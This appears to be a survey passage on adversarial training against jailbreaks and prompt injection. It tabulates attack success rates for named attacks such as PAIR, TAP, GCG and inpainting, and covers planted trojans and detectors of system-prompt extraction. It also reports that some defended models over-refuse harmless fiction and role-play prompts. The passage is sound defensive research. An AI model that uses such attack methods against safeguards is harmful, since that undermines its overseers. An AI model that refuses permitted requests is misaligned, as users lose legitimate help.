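Both papers compare their methods with Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes Self-RedTeam as zero-sum self-play, and trains its own attacker in advance so that the defender doesn't dominate. The next table gives attack success rates that Paulus and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used fixed sets of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

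| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| Separate models, judge gives scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full method, attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full method, judge scores each reply alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full method, no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

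The third row is the closest comparison with Self-RedTeam, because it differs mainly in using new rewards and separate models. These changes helped, but the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Training the attacker had a smaller effect than either having the judge compare replies or generating the training text with a running average of each model's recent weights.

*MAGIC* includes a similar test with Qwen2.5-7B and a different judge, Qwen3Guard. With a frozen attacker, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, compared with 19.8% for the full game. But the model complied with only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the full game. Training on the original harmful requests without an attacker also gave a 12.7% attack success rate, but that model complied with only 49.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The full game's advantage here is that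 its model refused fewer harmless requests, although more attacks succeeded against it.

Fixed prompts are easier to resist than attacks run against the finished model. Both papers therefore include tests against several automated attacks not used in training. PAIR and TAP produce readable requests, while GCG produces unreadable text. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench requests.

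| Attack | Paulus: original, Self-RedTeam, full method | Wen: original, Self-RedTeam, *MAGIC* |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0%, 37.2%, 7.2% | 44.4%, 31.9%, 25.3% |
| TAP | 48.8%, 40.3%, 10.0% | 63.8%, 40.0%, 35.6% |
| GCG | 61.6%, 23.4%, 25.3% | 43.9%, 22.5%, 11.3% |

The method of Paulus and colleagues worked best on the readable attacks, as expected, since its attacker was kept close to ordinary text. Comparing the two methods directly is risky because the papers used different attack software. Even against the original model, TAP's success rate differed by 15 points between the papers.

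Stronger attacks still succeeded against the *MAGIC* model on most requests. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 54.7%, down from 75.0% for the original model. In a test with multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies succeeded on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%.

The increase in refusals of harmless prompts also varies between models. The training by Paulus and colleagues lowered compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama 3.1-8B.

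### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, take a different approach to attacks nobody has listed. They split a network into early layers $f$, which turn the input into activations, and later layers $g$, which produce the output. The attacker changes the activations instead of the input:

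$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Activations probably represent concepts more compactly than raw text does, so a small change to them might trigger a failure that would take a very long search through prompts to find. A real attacker can't change the activations, so these changes are used only in training. Some altered activations can't result from any input, which may help the training cover failures that developers haven't found, but also makes $\varepsilon$ hard to interpret.

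The evidence was strongest for images. Casper and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 18 attacks from the ImageNet-UA researchers that it had not been trained on. They measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, and latent adversarial training improved it 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier tested on adversarial examples written by people, the advantage was only 1.1%.

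They also planted trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, and then tried to remove them by training the model further without that input. With Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training removed trojans better than adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, both methods made trojans more persistent. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks.

Later researchers often used a targeted version of latent adversarial training, which directs the changes to the model's internal activations towards particular harmful behaviours, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025). Hu and colleagues tested a latent-trained Llama 3-8B on 100 harmful requests, counting StrongREJECT scores above 0.5 as successes. The "Any" column counts a request if at least one attack succeeded, so it is the text equivalent of union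 error.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated original request | Inpainting | Any | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts and embedding changes | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

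Latent training protected the model well against four of the attacks but hardly at all against inpainting, in which a diffusion language model generates the prompts. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* found a similar weakness. Its attacks succeeded 57% of the time against a latent-trained model, even though the attacker had been trained against a different defended model.

How robust MixAT appears depends heavily on the test. *MixAT* (2025) trains on both rewritten prompts and continuous changes to the model's internal representation of the text. In its own tests, an unfamiliar attack called BEAST had a success rate of 0% on two models. Hu and colleagues tested a version that also trained on GCG, and the inpainting attack succeeded 77% of the time.

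The last row of the table is Hu and colleagues' method. They argue that earlier training covered small changes to known prompts but too few different prompts. They therefore use a diffusion language model to generate 16 effective prompts for each harmful behaviour, then train against worst-case changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words. Training on the generated prompts alone left the model open to Best-of-N, so the second step is also needed.

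But the training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the inpainting attack, so that attack was no longer unforeseen. Against the other four attacks, the method did about as well as MixAT. Its large lead in the "Any" column therefore shows the benefit of training on a strong type of attack but gives little evidence of transfer to unforeseen ones.

### Attack families held out of training

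A more direct test of transfer is to train on some attack families and measure success on others. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker no examples of jailbreaks and rewarded it with the product of two scores, one for getting a harmful answer and one for preserving the request's intent. A rewrite that scores 0.9 for the answer but 0.1 for intent earns 0.09, so the attacker can't score well by asking for something harmless.

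Training Llama 3.1-8B on the resulting attacks reduced its mean StrongREJECT score on five other attack families from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43.2%. For an otherwise identical defender trained only on PAIR attacks, the score dropped by 28.6%, even though PAIR was one of the five test families. This is good evidence that the variety of training attacks matters.

The gains were uneven. Scores fell by 46% to 75% for TAP, AutoDAN and PAP, but by only 20% to 28% for PAIR, which adapts to the model's refusals. On one of the two datasets, the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

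The defender also refused too much. It answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but complied with only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest. For the original model, Paulus and colleagues measured 84.4% and Wen and colleagues measured 90.8%. The defender rejected more safe prompts in the fiction and role-play categories than in any others, so some of the lower attack scores may come from refusing anything that resembles fiction or role-play.

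Other 2026 studies report nearly complete transfer. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. It rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.58% when trained on three families of attacks. In both cases it let through about 98% of benign requests, while its over-refusal rate, a separate measure, was about 10%. Because the rejection rates are averages, one family of attacks could still succeed much more often than the rest.

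*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector with a narrower task, recognising attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The paper held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average, with no false alarms.

Robustness may transfer to new attack families more easily than their names suggest. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, studied why adversarial training often fails on new jailbreaks, and found that most of them reuse a common set of skills. Training on varied combinations of these skills improved robustness to unseen attacks. If they are right, a family held out of training can still consist mostly of skills the model was trained on, just as perceptual training on images already covers many of the distortions in StAdv.

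### A large-scale test on prompt injection

The largest published experiment of this kind concerns prompt injection, in which text in a website, email or file is meant to make a model act against its user's instructions. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to attack many defenders while the defenders learned to resist. The attacker's and defenders' rewards were usually not exact opposites, because a defender also had to finish its original task. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against a frozen one.

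OpenAI then used the attacker's prompts to train GPT-5.6. The company trained on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of these held-out attacks, depending on the test. It also resisted every attack in a fixed set that people wrote for a 2025 competition. When the trained attacker could try new prompts in the same scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time.

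The same attacker wrote prompts for training and for much of the testing, so these tests vary the tasks more than the source of the attacks. The attacker also had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations, and images, so the results may not carry over to these cases.
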